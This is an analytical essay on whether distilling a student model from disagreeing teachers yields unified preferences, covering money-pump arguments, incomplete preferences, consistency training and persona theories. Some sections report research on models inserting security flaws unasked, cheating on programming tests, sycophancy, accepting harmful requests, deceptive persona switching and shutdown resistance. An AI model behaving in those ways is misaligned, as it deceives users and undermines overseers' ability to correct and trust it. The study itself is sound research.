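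The general proof works the same way. Suppose a system prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. It can adopt a preference for C over A with one probability and for B over C with another. Raising the first probability makes C more frequent, and raising the second makes it less frequent. Both effects are continuous, so some combination of the two probabilities leaves the frequency of C unchanged while replacing some A outcomes with B. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences strongly incomplete and show that a system without them already acts like a utility maximiser. They conclude that the members of a committee gain by becoming a single utility maximiser.

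They also name several weaknesses in the argument. One is that John and David judge each swap without looking ahead, but sign the contract only for the sake of future swaps. Wentworth and Lorell reply that a designer, evolution or gradient descent could shape a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance, so the agent wouldn't need to look ahead itself.

The contract may also have to be a policy that changes with new evidence, because mushroom becomes worth holding if many people turn out to be offering sausage for it. Finally, if John and David disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no probabilities that both would accept. Bets between them might still make a deal possible, much as they did in Critch's cake example.

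### Avoiding losses without a complete ranking

Thornley rejects the first premise of the general argument. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem describes which preferences fit an expected utility function but does not mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The often-cited complete class theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's money pumps depend on further assumptions about how the agent chooses, and his pumps for the axioms other than completeness assume completeness.

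Completeness rules out what Thornley calls preferential gaps. Someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. If they were indifferent, they would now prefer the egg with the dollar. Forcing a model to choose hides such a gap, but an experimenter can look for one by slightly improving one of the options.

The money pump for completeness begins with an agent that has A. It has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−, a slightly worse version of A. It could swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up worse off, but its preferences don't require either swap. Thornley suggests that the agent can prevent this loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, it would then keep B. This policy never requires the agent to act against a preference, provided its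 strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices.

Petersen (2023) proves a more general result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. An agent that compares whole plans and discards any plan that is worse than another never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. If John and David knew that an offer of pepperoni would follow, this rule would let them accept anchovy first without signing a contract.

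Petersen argues that such rules do not gradually complete the agent's preferences when the agent knows which decisions it may face, even though each choice restricts later ones. Petersen also proves that in some cases where unforeseen options appear, there are always some options between which the agent's choice remains arbitrary. Wentworth objected that once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if it had a complete ranking that fits the plan. In his view, the agent's preferences still become complete, but at the beginning.

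Both can be right about a distilled student, because it might show a complete ranking within a single conversation but choose arbitrarily between rankings across conversations.

Rationality can still constrain incomplete preferences. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes contains the egg and which the album, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. However the coin lands, an agent with a preferential gap between the egg and the album has no preference between the contents of the boxes. But the left box offers the same chances of the egg and the album as the right box, plus a dollar. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that the agent should prefer the left box. The agent could do so and keep its gap between the egg and the album.

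The second premise is also open to doubt, because coherence takes effort. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable, and cites work by Adam Bales that finds that doing so has considerable downsides and limited benefits. An agent with limited computing power may do better by tolerating a few inconsistencies that nobody is likely to exploit.

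These replies undermine the claim that every capable agent must have a utility function. They are compatible with the weaker claim that if an agent loses something because of its inconsistencies, and some process detects the loss and changes the agent, that process will tend to remove the inconsistencies. The argument applies to distillation only if distillation includes such a process.

### Imitation does not reward signing the contract

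Suppose a student learns from records of the decisions John and David make as a committee. The committee refuses to swap mushroom for anchovy 99% of the time, and an ideal student learns to do the same. If the student instead acted as if the contract were in force and accepted 99% of the time, its divergence from its teachers, measured in either direction, would be about 4.5 nats on every such offer. Imitation never rewards the student for signing the contract, because the loss doesn't count the extra pepperoni. A network might still depart from its teachers if a single ranking were easier to learn.

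Averaging can also create a preferential gap that neither teacher has. Suppose Teacher 1 wants the egg and Teacher 2 wants the album. Both prefer more money when nothing else differs, but neither would give up its favourite for $100. A student that copies the arithmetic pool picks the egg half the time, whether or not it comes with $100. A single noisy ranking could not produce this pattern, because the student reliably prefers the egg with $100 to the egg alone. Chawla and colleagues tested for this sort of violation.

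A trader could exploit this student. If the student starts with the egg and $100, it swaps them for the album half the time, and in half of those cases it then swaps the album for the egg alone. It loses the $100 in 25% of cases, which neither teacher would ever do. But, as with the three one-cent swaps, a student that learned from whole conversations, each written by one teacher, would keep the album after the first swap. It would follow Thornley's policy through imitation alone, without ranking the options the same way in every conversation.

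Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves a similar result for beliefs. Suppose half of a training corpus comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from an author who denies it, and each has a recognisable style. If the strength of the link between style and author is ρ, the ideal imitator gives the claim a probability of

(1 + ρ)/2 in the first style and (1 − ρ)/2 in the second

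With ρ = 0.6, the imitator gives the claim a probability of 80% in one style and 20% in the other. A trader can buy a bet that pays one dollar if the claim is true for 20 cents in the second style, sell the same bet for 80 cents in the first, and keep 60 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data or a larger model would not help, because the imitator already matches its corpus perfectly. The loss never compares the imitator's answers to the same question in two styles.

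The result also applies to preferences. If most formal prompts came from a teacher that prefers tea and most casual ones from a teacher that prefers coffee, the ideal student would trade coffee for tea in a formal conversation and tea for coffee in a casual one, perhaps paying a small fee each time.

### Where the pressure could come from

The teachers might bargain before distillation. If John and David had signed their contract before anyone recorded their decisions, the student would learn the ranking in the contract. If they drew new random numbers for every episode, though, David would give up his veto in only seven episodes out of nine, and the student would learn to accept pepperoni for anchovy only that often. A debate between the teachers might lead to a bargain, but debating which answer is correct wouldn't necessarily settle what they want.

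The designer's combining rule can also take the place of bargaining. Averaging John's and David's utilities gives cheese 0, mushroom 1.5, anchovy 2, pepperoni 2.5 and sausage 4, which is the same order as in the contract. If both choose by the softmax formula, geometric pooling produces a student with these utilities. The base-relative rule of Narang and colleagues instead leaves a probability unchanged when one teacher would raise it and the other would lower it. This resembles a committee with vetoes, with the base model in the role of the current pizza, so the student would inherit the gaps in the committee's preferences.

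Reinforcement learning after distillation is the most likely source of further pressure, because it can reward outcomes. A developer could train the student on the pizza task and reward it according to the average of the two men's utilities for the final pizza. The reward would then favor accepting anchovy in place of mushroom, but the developer would already have combined the preferences by writing the reward. A penalty for dominated outcomes alone would constrain the student much less. It would discourage the student from ending up with mushroom when pepperoni was available, but an agent that always sided with John or always sided with David could avoid that too.

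The format of human feedback also creates pressure towards completeness. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who supply preference data usually have to pick one of two responses and cannot call them incomparable, which it considers a flaw in current alignment methods. A reward model trained on such data ranks all responses to any single prompt.

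The student can rank the same options differently for different prompts. If formal and casual users gave opposite feedback, reinforcement learning would reward the student for continuing to switch between rankings. To push the student towards unified preferences, training has to compare its behaviour across contexts or penalise it for losses that build up across them.

### What happens when training penalises inconsistency

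The most direct evidence is about beliefs. Dragonevskiy first measured four small open models. By the main measure, they were already close to consistent within a single question format. But a trader could exploit inconsistencies between yes-or-no questions in Russian and true-or-false questions in English to make an average guaranteed profit of 0.02 to 0.15 per unit staked.

Dragonevskiy then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer factual questions. In some runs, the loss also included the largest profit a trader could make from two kinds of inconsistency: probabilities for a claim and its negation that do not add up to one, and different probabilities for the same claim in the two formats. A separate calibration term pulled the model's probabilities towards the known truth. The table shows results on new questions, and smaller profits mean greater consistency.

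| Measure | Before training | Facts only | Facts and calibration | Facts, calibration and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from negations (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Profit across formats (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |
| Profit from transitivity (mean) | 0.0036 | 0.020 | – | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | – | 84.8% |

Training on facts alone made the model much more accurate but no more consistent. Only the penalty for inconsistency reduced the disagreement between formats, and it did so without lowering accuracy. The penalty did not cover transitivity (if one mountain is higher than a second, and the second is higher than a third, then the first is higher than the third), yet consistency improved there too. This suggests that becoming more capable at a task is not enough to unify a model across contexts, but that penalizing inconsistency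 directly can help.

A model can also lower the penalty by becoming consistent but inaccurate, as happened in two of four runs without the calibration term. Some of these failures gave every claim a probability of about one half, and others gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the full method roughly halved the profit across formats, from 0.059 to 0.030, but one of the four runs again lost most of its factual accuracy. Preferences have no known truth for a calibration term to use, so a penalty on inconsistent preferences might just teach a model to be indifferent or to pick an arbitrary ranking.

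Training can give a model a particular set of preferences. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained an open model to have one of two chosen levels of risk aversion and accurately recovered both levels from its choices on new menus. They also found that language models can be coherent about the economic content of a choice and still respond to features that should be irrelevant. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) describes a seven-billion-parameter model trained on 2,100 economic problems, first with supervised learning and then with reinforcement learning. The model improved on tests of economic reasoning and in games with several players, but a model could get better at solving problems about rational choice without making its own choices more consistent.

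Reinforcement learning can also train agents to keep preferential gaps. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues, who wanted agents that would not resist being switched off. They designed a reward for choosing randomly between shorter and longer episodes and performing well at whatever length resulted. In simple grid worlds, the agents came close to the best possible score for both random choice and performance. So whether reinforcement learning completes an agent's preferences depends on the reward.

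Models give mixed evidence after ordinary post-training. *AI Revealed Preferences* finds that preference cycles are rarer in more capable models. This fits the coherence argument, but better reasoning or cleaner data could also explain it. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews tests in which models divide a budget between two goods. GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on an index where 1 means that the choices fit a utility function. In another study it reviews, giving models roles such as biotechnology expert or economist made their choices substantially less consistent. If a role in the prompt can reduce consistency, combining several teachers' habits in one student might too.

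A model's preferences can also be more unified on some subjects than on others. One ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices in the car dilemmas, but its choices between jokes needed the equivalent of about three. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models absorb conflicting perspectives from text by millions of authors and from many annotators' feedback. If so, post-training could add disagreements as well as remove them.

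### When every policy counts as coherent

All of this assumes that a student whose preferences change with its input is less coherent than one whose preferences don't. A sceptic can deny that because, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes, expected utility can describe any behaviour if it applies to whole histories of actions.

*One path to coherence*, a post about models trained to predict text, argues that an agent with cyclic preferences could become coherent without changing its behaviour, by coming to value giving the answers it already gives. An ideal predictor is coherent in this way. It is indifferent to what happens in the world, and its utility function covers only its own outputs, given its inputs, so it is perfectly coherent even while it imitates someone with cyclic preferences. For a model that is already close to an ideal predictor, this may be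 the simplest route to coherence, since acting on preferences about the world would conflict with many of its existing habits.

If that is right, a distilled student's tendency towards coherence might preserve its switching between preferences. The student could satisfy every axiom and still pay a trader for a series of swaps that leaves it with what it had at the start.

The question becomes meaningful again once we decide in advance what the preferences are about. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) consider an agent that moves between states in a deterministic world where only the final state has value. Suppose the agent can move from any state to any other at each step but always stays where it is. This policy is optimal only if every state is at least as good as every other, which means the agent is indifferent between all of them. If individual steps could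 also be rewarded, any policy would be optimal for some set of rewards.

For a distilled student, the corresponding restriction is to define preferences over outcomes, such as which drink the user receives or how much money remains, and to exclude the student's own words. As before, the experimenter must also decide which differences in wording are irrelevant, and Dragonevskiy defends the theorem about the two authors on this basis. In the training corpus, style is evidence about who is writing, so the imitator makes no error in using it. But a user can choose the language or format of a question, and that choice does not affect whether the claim is true.

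The restriction also shows where outside pressure would act. *One path to coherence* observes that an agent can make its preferences consistent by having them depend on its inputs and still lose resources, and that competition will favour agents that keep their resources. Suppose a company tries out many students as purchasing agents and keeps those with the most money left at the end of the month. It would tend to drop a student that buys and resells the same goods at a loss whenever the wording of the offers changes, even if that student's preferences over its own outputs are coherent.

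## Does training tend to form one set of goals inside a network?

Competition can only select among students that already exist. A student's preferences might also become unified earlier, during training, because of how networks learn. Several accounts of how goals form make different predictions about a student whose teachers disagree.

Suppose two teachers help people choose between services. One supervises travel questions and recommends the cheapest option. The other supervises delivery questions and recommends the fastest. After the student learns to copy both, someone asks it to choose between a cheap, slow builder and a fast, expensive one.

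### Learned optimisation

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) uses the term "mesa-optimiser" for a network that has learned to search over possible actions and pick the one that does best on an objective it represents internally. Training might produce a mesa-optimiser because a search procedure plus a goal can be more compact than a separate rule for every situation. If training also favours simple objectives, the network may learn a simple goal that fits the training data but differs from what the developer wanted.

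This account seems to predict that the student will learn one objective, such as a fixed trade-off between price and speed, and apply it to builders too. But a single trade-off is only simpler overall if the student loses little by ignoring the disagreement. Suppose each teacher picks its favourite 95% of the time, and a compromising student picks each option half the time. Its loss is about 0.714 bits higher per disputed choice than that of a student that switches by subject, or about 714 bits over 1,000 such choices. A rule such as "price for travel, speed for deliveries" probably takes far fewer bits to store, so the simplest objective that fits the data may well include the switch, and the data don't determine how the switch extends to builders.

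The account's weakest assumption is that search is an easy way to fit the data. A student can copy these recommendations by recognising low prices and short delivery times, without predicting any consequences. The case for search is stronger if the student is later trained with reinforcement learning on long, varied tasks, where memorised responses are less likely to be enough.

### Shard theory

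Alexander Turner and Quintin Pope proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain human values. The theory starts with many small drives instead of one objective. A child who enjoys the taste of juice becomes more likely to repeat the thoughts and movements that led to it. Eventually the child develops a "juice shard", a drive that affects decisions mainly when juice seems to be available.

Our student might similarly learn a price drive that travel questions activate and a speed drive that delivery questions activate. A question about sending a parcel by train could activate both. If each drive adds to an option's logit, then

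logit(option) = a(question) × cheapness + b(question) × speed

where a and b measure how strongly the question activates each drive. This student behaves like a geometric pool whose weights change with the question. It would treat the builder question according to whether it looked more like travel or more like a delivery.

Under shard theory, an agent's drives could also become unified later. An agent that can predict its own behaviour might notice that its drives lead it to take actions that undo each other, and settle on a compromise, much as John and David did with their contract.

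That bargaining step is the most doubtful part. It isn't obvious how a drive that is active only in some contexts could keep its influence in others, so the student would need another mechanism that plans ahead and represents both drives. The theory also relies on reward, which distillation on teacher-written text doesn't provide, although the token scores in on-policy distillation come closer. Shard theory therefore gives a better reason to expect the student to switch between drives at first than to expect it to unify them later.

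### Persona selection

Language models may not need to build new goals during distillation, because they have already learned to imitate people who have goals. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that predicting text teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. On this view, training a model to slip security flaws into code unasked can make it malicious in other ways (emergent misalignment) because a person who writes such code is more likely to be malicious in other ways too.

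*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports the claim that post-training reuses older personas. From early versions of a model, the researchers extracted directions of internal activity that correspond to character traits. Adding these directions to the post-trained model's activity still changed its behaviour.

The Assistant's preferences can also affect text the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless probability problem and a request to help poison a city's water. When the model continued the message, the coin landed on the harmless task 88% of the time and on the harmful one 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, the model before post-training usually gave each result a probability of about 50%. This is evidence that training can spread a preference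 beyond the setting in which it was learned, but aversion to mass poisoning is an easy case, so we can't infer much from it about teachers that weigh price and speed differently.

The prediction for a distilled student depends on whether one plausible character would give both teachers' answers. Many people like cheap travel and hate waiting for parcels, so the student could learn a single persona with both preferences. It is harder to imagine one character who firmly refuses a request in a formal conversation but happily helps with it in a casual one.

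The student might then switch between personas. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Switching to Bob would mislead users even though neither persona is lying. A distilled student could likewise have two coherent personas and a simple mechanism that chooses between them, without the whole system having one set of goals.

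Conflicting evidence could also produce an inconsistent character. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned correctly that it does, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model had learned both that the Assistant is knowledgeable and that it answers no to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions. If they are right, a model distilled from disagreeing teachers could contradict itself within a single answer.

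The main uncertainty is whether personas account for all of a model's goals. Marks and colleagues are unsure, and point out that networks have learned chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, with no human characters to draw on. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that reinforcement learning also trains mechanisms that have little to do with any character, which generate answers and choose between them, and that it adds its own biases.

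Some evidence supports this criticism. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model trained on documents about misaligned AI after its initial pretraining. The documents made the model less aligned in similar situations, but the effect tended to disappear after it was trained to reason. However, Marks and colleagues say that the persona account did not seem to become less useful to them during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. Theirs is an informal impression, while OpenAI's result comes from an experiment on only one model.

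### When a habit spreads beyond its context

The persona account doesn't explain when a habit learned from one teacher will spread to another teacher's subject. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour in every context, along with local personas that particular prompts bring out. A habit should then spread widely if training changes the default persona, but if training changes only a local persona, the habit should stay confined to the prompts that bring out that persona.

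Researchers first trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests when it had no system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation), and it then accepted all of them. When a system prompt told it to refuse, it still accepted 26.2%, while the original model accepted none. When a system prompt told the original model to comply, it accepted 76.1%. Instructions changed each model's default behaviour but didn't fully override it.

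The main experiment trained two language models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four behaviours, including flattering users and mentioning goblins. Each behaviour was trained separately under 15 different system prompts, which produced 120 trained models. The researchers measured narrowness, the rate of a behaviour under its training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. They also measured how far each prompt had moved the model's internal activity from its default before training. Behaviours learned under prompts that had moved this activity further stayed narrower, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

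Zhao and colleagues then changed the distance directly. They first trained a model to respond to ordinary web text under a "playful" prompt as it would by default, then taught it new behaviours under that prompt. Narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percentage points for sycophancy and from 18.5 to about zero for cheating on programming tests. It fell less for goblins, from 61.9 to 51.3. Training the playful prompt to resemble other personas also reduced narrowness in most cases, so closeness to the default probably does not fully explain the effect.

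This suggests that the result of distillation depends on the prompts as well as the teachers. The teachers' habits are more likely to spread and conflict if both supervise conversations with the default prompt, and more likely to stay separate in the student if each teacher has its own unusual system prompt. The experiments didn't teach one model two opposed behaviours, so they don't show which habit would dominate.

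### Can strengthening a good persona strengthen a bad one?

Some users have found that models become easier to prompt into a hostile role after they are trained to be helpful. They call this the Waluigi effect, after the villainous counterpart of the video-game character Luigi. Lee and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation, using the same geometric pooling they applied to groups of agents.

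They treat the model's distribution P as a geometric pool of personas P_i with weights β_i that add up to one. Each persona has a profile,

v_i(o) = log P_i(o) − Σ_x P(x) log P_i(x)

which shows how much the persona favours outcome o compared with its average over the model's outcomes. If the weights change by small amounts Δβ_i, the model's log-probabilities change by approximately

ΔL(o) ≈ Σ_i Δβ_i v_i(o)

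Suppose training adds δ to the weight of a benevolent persona H, but the model's overall behaviour can change by at most a small amount ε. The extra weight alone would change behaviour by δ‖v_H‖, where ‖v_H‖ is the typical size of H's profile. If this exceeds ε, the other weights must change to cancel part of it. Personas that favour outcomes similar to H's must lose weight, or personas that favour opposite outcomes must gain it.

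An example with three personas shows how the antagonist can gain:

| Persona | Chance of a kind reply | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Antagonistic | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The pool gives a kind reply 61% of the time both before and after training, so its ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal that the training made the model worse. If a prompt then switched off the benevolent persona and left the other two in the same proportion to each other, unkind replies would rise to 68% with the old weights and to 79% with the new ones.

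This depends heavily on the limit on behavioural change. Without it, training could take the extra 0.1 from the neutral persona alone. Kind replies would rise to 66%, and the antagonist would keep its old weight. Lee and colleagues justify the limit by showing that a pool that benefits all its members remains possible if the change is small enough, but nothing in ordinary training requires that it remain possible. A penalty for moving away from the starting model is a more realistic source of the limit, though developers who train a model to be kinder usually want its behaviour to change.

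The paper also gives a simplified case that can't occur. It assumes that there is only one antagonistic persona and that no other persona loses weight, and concludes that the antagonist must gain weight if the limit is tight enough. But the weights add up to one, so if the benevolent persona gains weight and the others lose none, the antagonist must lose weight. The general inequality still holds, but it forces the antagonist's weight up only if another persona loses weight, as the neutral persona did in the example.

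Whether a model contains an antagonist also depends partly on how we describe the model. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution without zeros can be written in many ways as a geometric pool of two or more different components. They say that their personas need not correspond to identifiable parts of a real network. A student that copies a geometric pool learns only its teachers' combined output, so it need not contain them as separate parts. If it does, later training that strengthens one teacher's goals while penalising any change in behaviour might also strengthen the opposing teacher's goals. An experimenter could test this by prompting the student to act like the opposing teacher before and after that training.

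### Limited capacity

A small student may have to use the same machinery to imitate both teachers, but that doesn't mean it must also share their goals.

Suppose the student gives option o in subject c a utility u(o, c). A student with plenty of capacity could store a separate value for every option in every subject. A very limited student might store one value per option and one multiplier per subject:

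u(o, c) = s_c × v_o

If the teachers have exactly opposite preferences, this student can copy both perfectly by storing one teacher's values and setting the multiplier to 1 in that teacher's subject and −1 in the other's. The student then has opposite goals in the two subjects, even though it uses almost all the same parameters for both.

Unrelated preferences are harder to combine. Suppose the thrifty teacher gives four options utilities of (2, −2, 0, 0) and the hurried teacher gives them (0, 0, 1, −1). The best fit by squared error copies the thrifty teacher exactly and sets the multiplier for the hurried teacher's subject to zero. The student is then indifferent between the options in that subject, although neither teacher is. A real student has a more complicated loss and many more ways to store preferences, but this case shows that limited capacity can erase one teacher's preferences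 instead of producing a compromise.

Limited capacity would favour a shared ranking most clearly when the teachers nearly agree, because one set of values then fits both well. The argument also assumes that capacity is scarce enough to matter, but a language model with billions of weights can probably store a switch between two rankings easily. Men and colleagues attributed the small student's single reasoning template to the direction of the divergence, so it isn't clear evidence that capacity was short.

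### What networks learn from contradictory sources

Training a network on contradictory data can test whether a simplicity bias makes it drop one of two sources. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small networks from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in some datasets, while in others they followed one false rule for each type of problem, which made the wrong solutions as consistent as the correct ones.

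Krestnikov measured how much probability each network gave the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one that the error generator could have written. A network that simply reproduced the frequencies in its data would score 50%. The two larger models in the table learned from a different set of problems, and their results are for new problems:

| Errors in the wrong source | 86 million parameters | 418 million | 3.08 billion |
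|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.0% | 56.8% | 56.6% |
| Consistent false rule | 48.8% | 50.2% | 49.3% |

The networks modestly preferred correct solutions to random errors, but they had almost no preference for correct solutions over those from a consistent false rule, and learned both about equally. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the network preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when it supplied 80%, the network did so in 90%.

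We would expect this result from a student that copies an arithmetic pool, and it counts against the idea that simplicity alone will make a student choose between two consistent teachers. Krestnikov also varied how many constants the network had to store for a false rule. The correct solution's share was 55.6% with one constant and between 51% and 53% with 4, 16 or 64, whereas it should have risen as the false rule became more complicated if networks preferred simpler sources.

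The first of those figures is an exception to the main result, because the rule with one constant was consistent and still lost some probability to the correct solution. That rule changed only the first multiplication in each problem, and Krestnikov has no full explanation for the difference. A network may also fail to learn a complicated rule, in which case the result is weak evidence of whether it prefers simple ones.

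Whether errors were random mattered more when the network always wrote its most probable next token. With this method, 86-million-parameter networks trained with random errors solved 52.8% of problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with a consistent false rule. Random errors split probability among many wrong answers, just as they split the votes when several teachers vote.

The analogy with disagreeing values is imperfect because goals, unlike mathematics problems, don't have correct answers. The consistent false rule is the closer comparison, since nothing in its form marks it as an error. The prompts also didn't indicate which source had written the solution, whereas a distilled student can use a prompt's subject or style to determine which teacher to follow.

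### How coherent are language models' preferences?

Studies of trained models can show whether ordinary training ends in something like a single ranking of outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers to estimate how often each model preferred one outcome to the other.

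They then fitted a utility function with random variation. Each outcome x has an average utility μ_x and a variance σ_x², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A good fit means that one noisy ranking describes most of the model's choices. Larger models had more decisive preferences and fitted utility functions better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a preference cycle. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

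Larger models were more coherent, but if limited capacity were the main source of unity, smaller ones should have been. However, better reasoning could also explain this trend, as well as the similar one in *AI Revealed Preferences*.

*Incoherent Values?* tested whether such preferences extend sensibly to new options. Its authors took 100 of these outcomes and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, making a ladder of seven steps. They compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. As an outcome improves, a model with coherent preferences should choose it at least as often over the same statement. The table shows how often this held across all seven steps:

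| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning before answering made every GPT-5.4 model more coherent, and the smallest model with reasoning was more coherent than the largest without it. Model size had a less consistent effect, since Mini was more coherent than the full model both with and without reasoning. GLM-4.5, however, became less coherent when it reasoned.

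Results also varied by subject: with reasoning, the models kept the right order in 89% of comparisons about life and species but only 39% of those about personal freedom. The authors suggest that human writing contains more disagreement about personal freedom and that the models reproduce it. This would fit a student model that keeps its teachers' disagreements, although only three of the 100 ladders concerned personal freedom.

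The two studies conflict less than they appear to. A ladder fails if any of its six steps goes even slightly the wrong way. If each step independently held 92% of the time, the whole ladder would pass about 61% of the time, close to the average in *Incoherent Values?*. A ladder can also fail without a cycle in the model's preferences. For example, a model might choose a good outcome over a fixed statement 90% of the time, but choose a better version of that outcome over the same statement 80% of the time. It still prefers both outcomes to the statement.

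The ladder test can also be too lenient. A model passes if it rejects all seven versions every time, because its choices never move in the wrong direction. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, whose choices changed little from one step to the next. With reasoning, it had the highest pass rate of any model but the lowest share of comparisons with a clear upward trend, at 58%.

*Incoherent Values?* conjectures that distillation itself may make models more coherent, because developers often distil small models from larger ones and Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4. This evidence is weak because the study didn't examine how OpenAI trained either model, and Nano, the smallest of the three, was the least coherent without reasoning. Even if Mini was distilled from the full model, distillation from a single teacher doesn't show what happens when teachers disagree.

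Neither study compared a composite with its student. An experimenter could do so by giving the teachers, the composite and the student the same choices, but would have to analyse each subject and wording separately before averaging. Suppose a student ranks tea above coffee above juice for 70% of wordings and the reverse for the other 30%. Across all wordings, it prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and tea to juice, each 70% of the time. A search for cycles in these averages would find none, even though the student has two opposite rankings.
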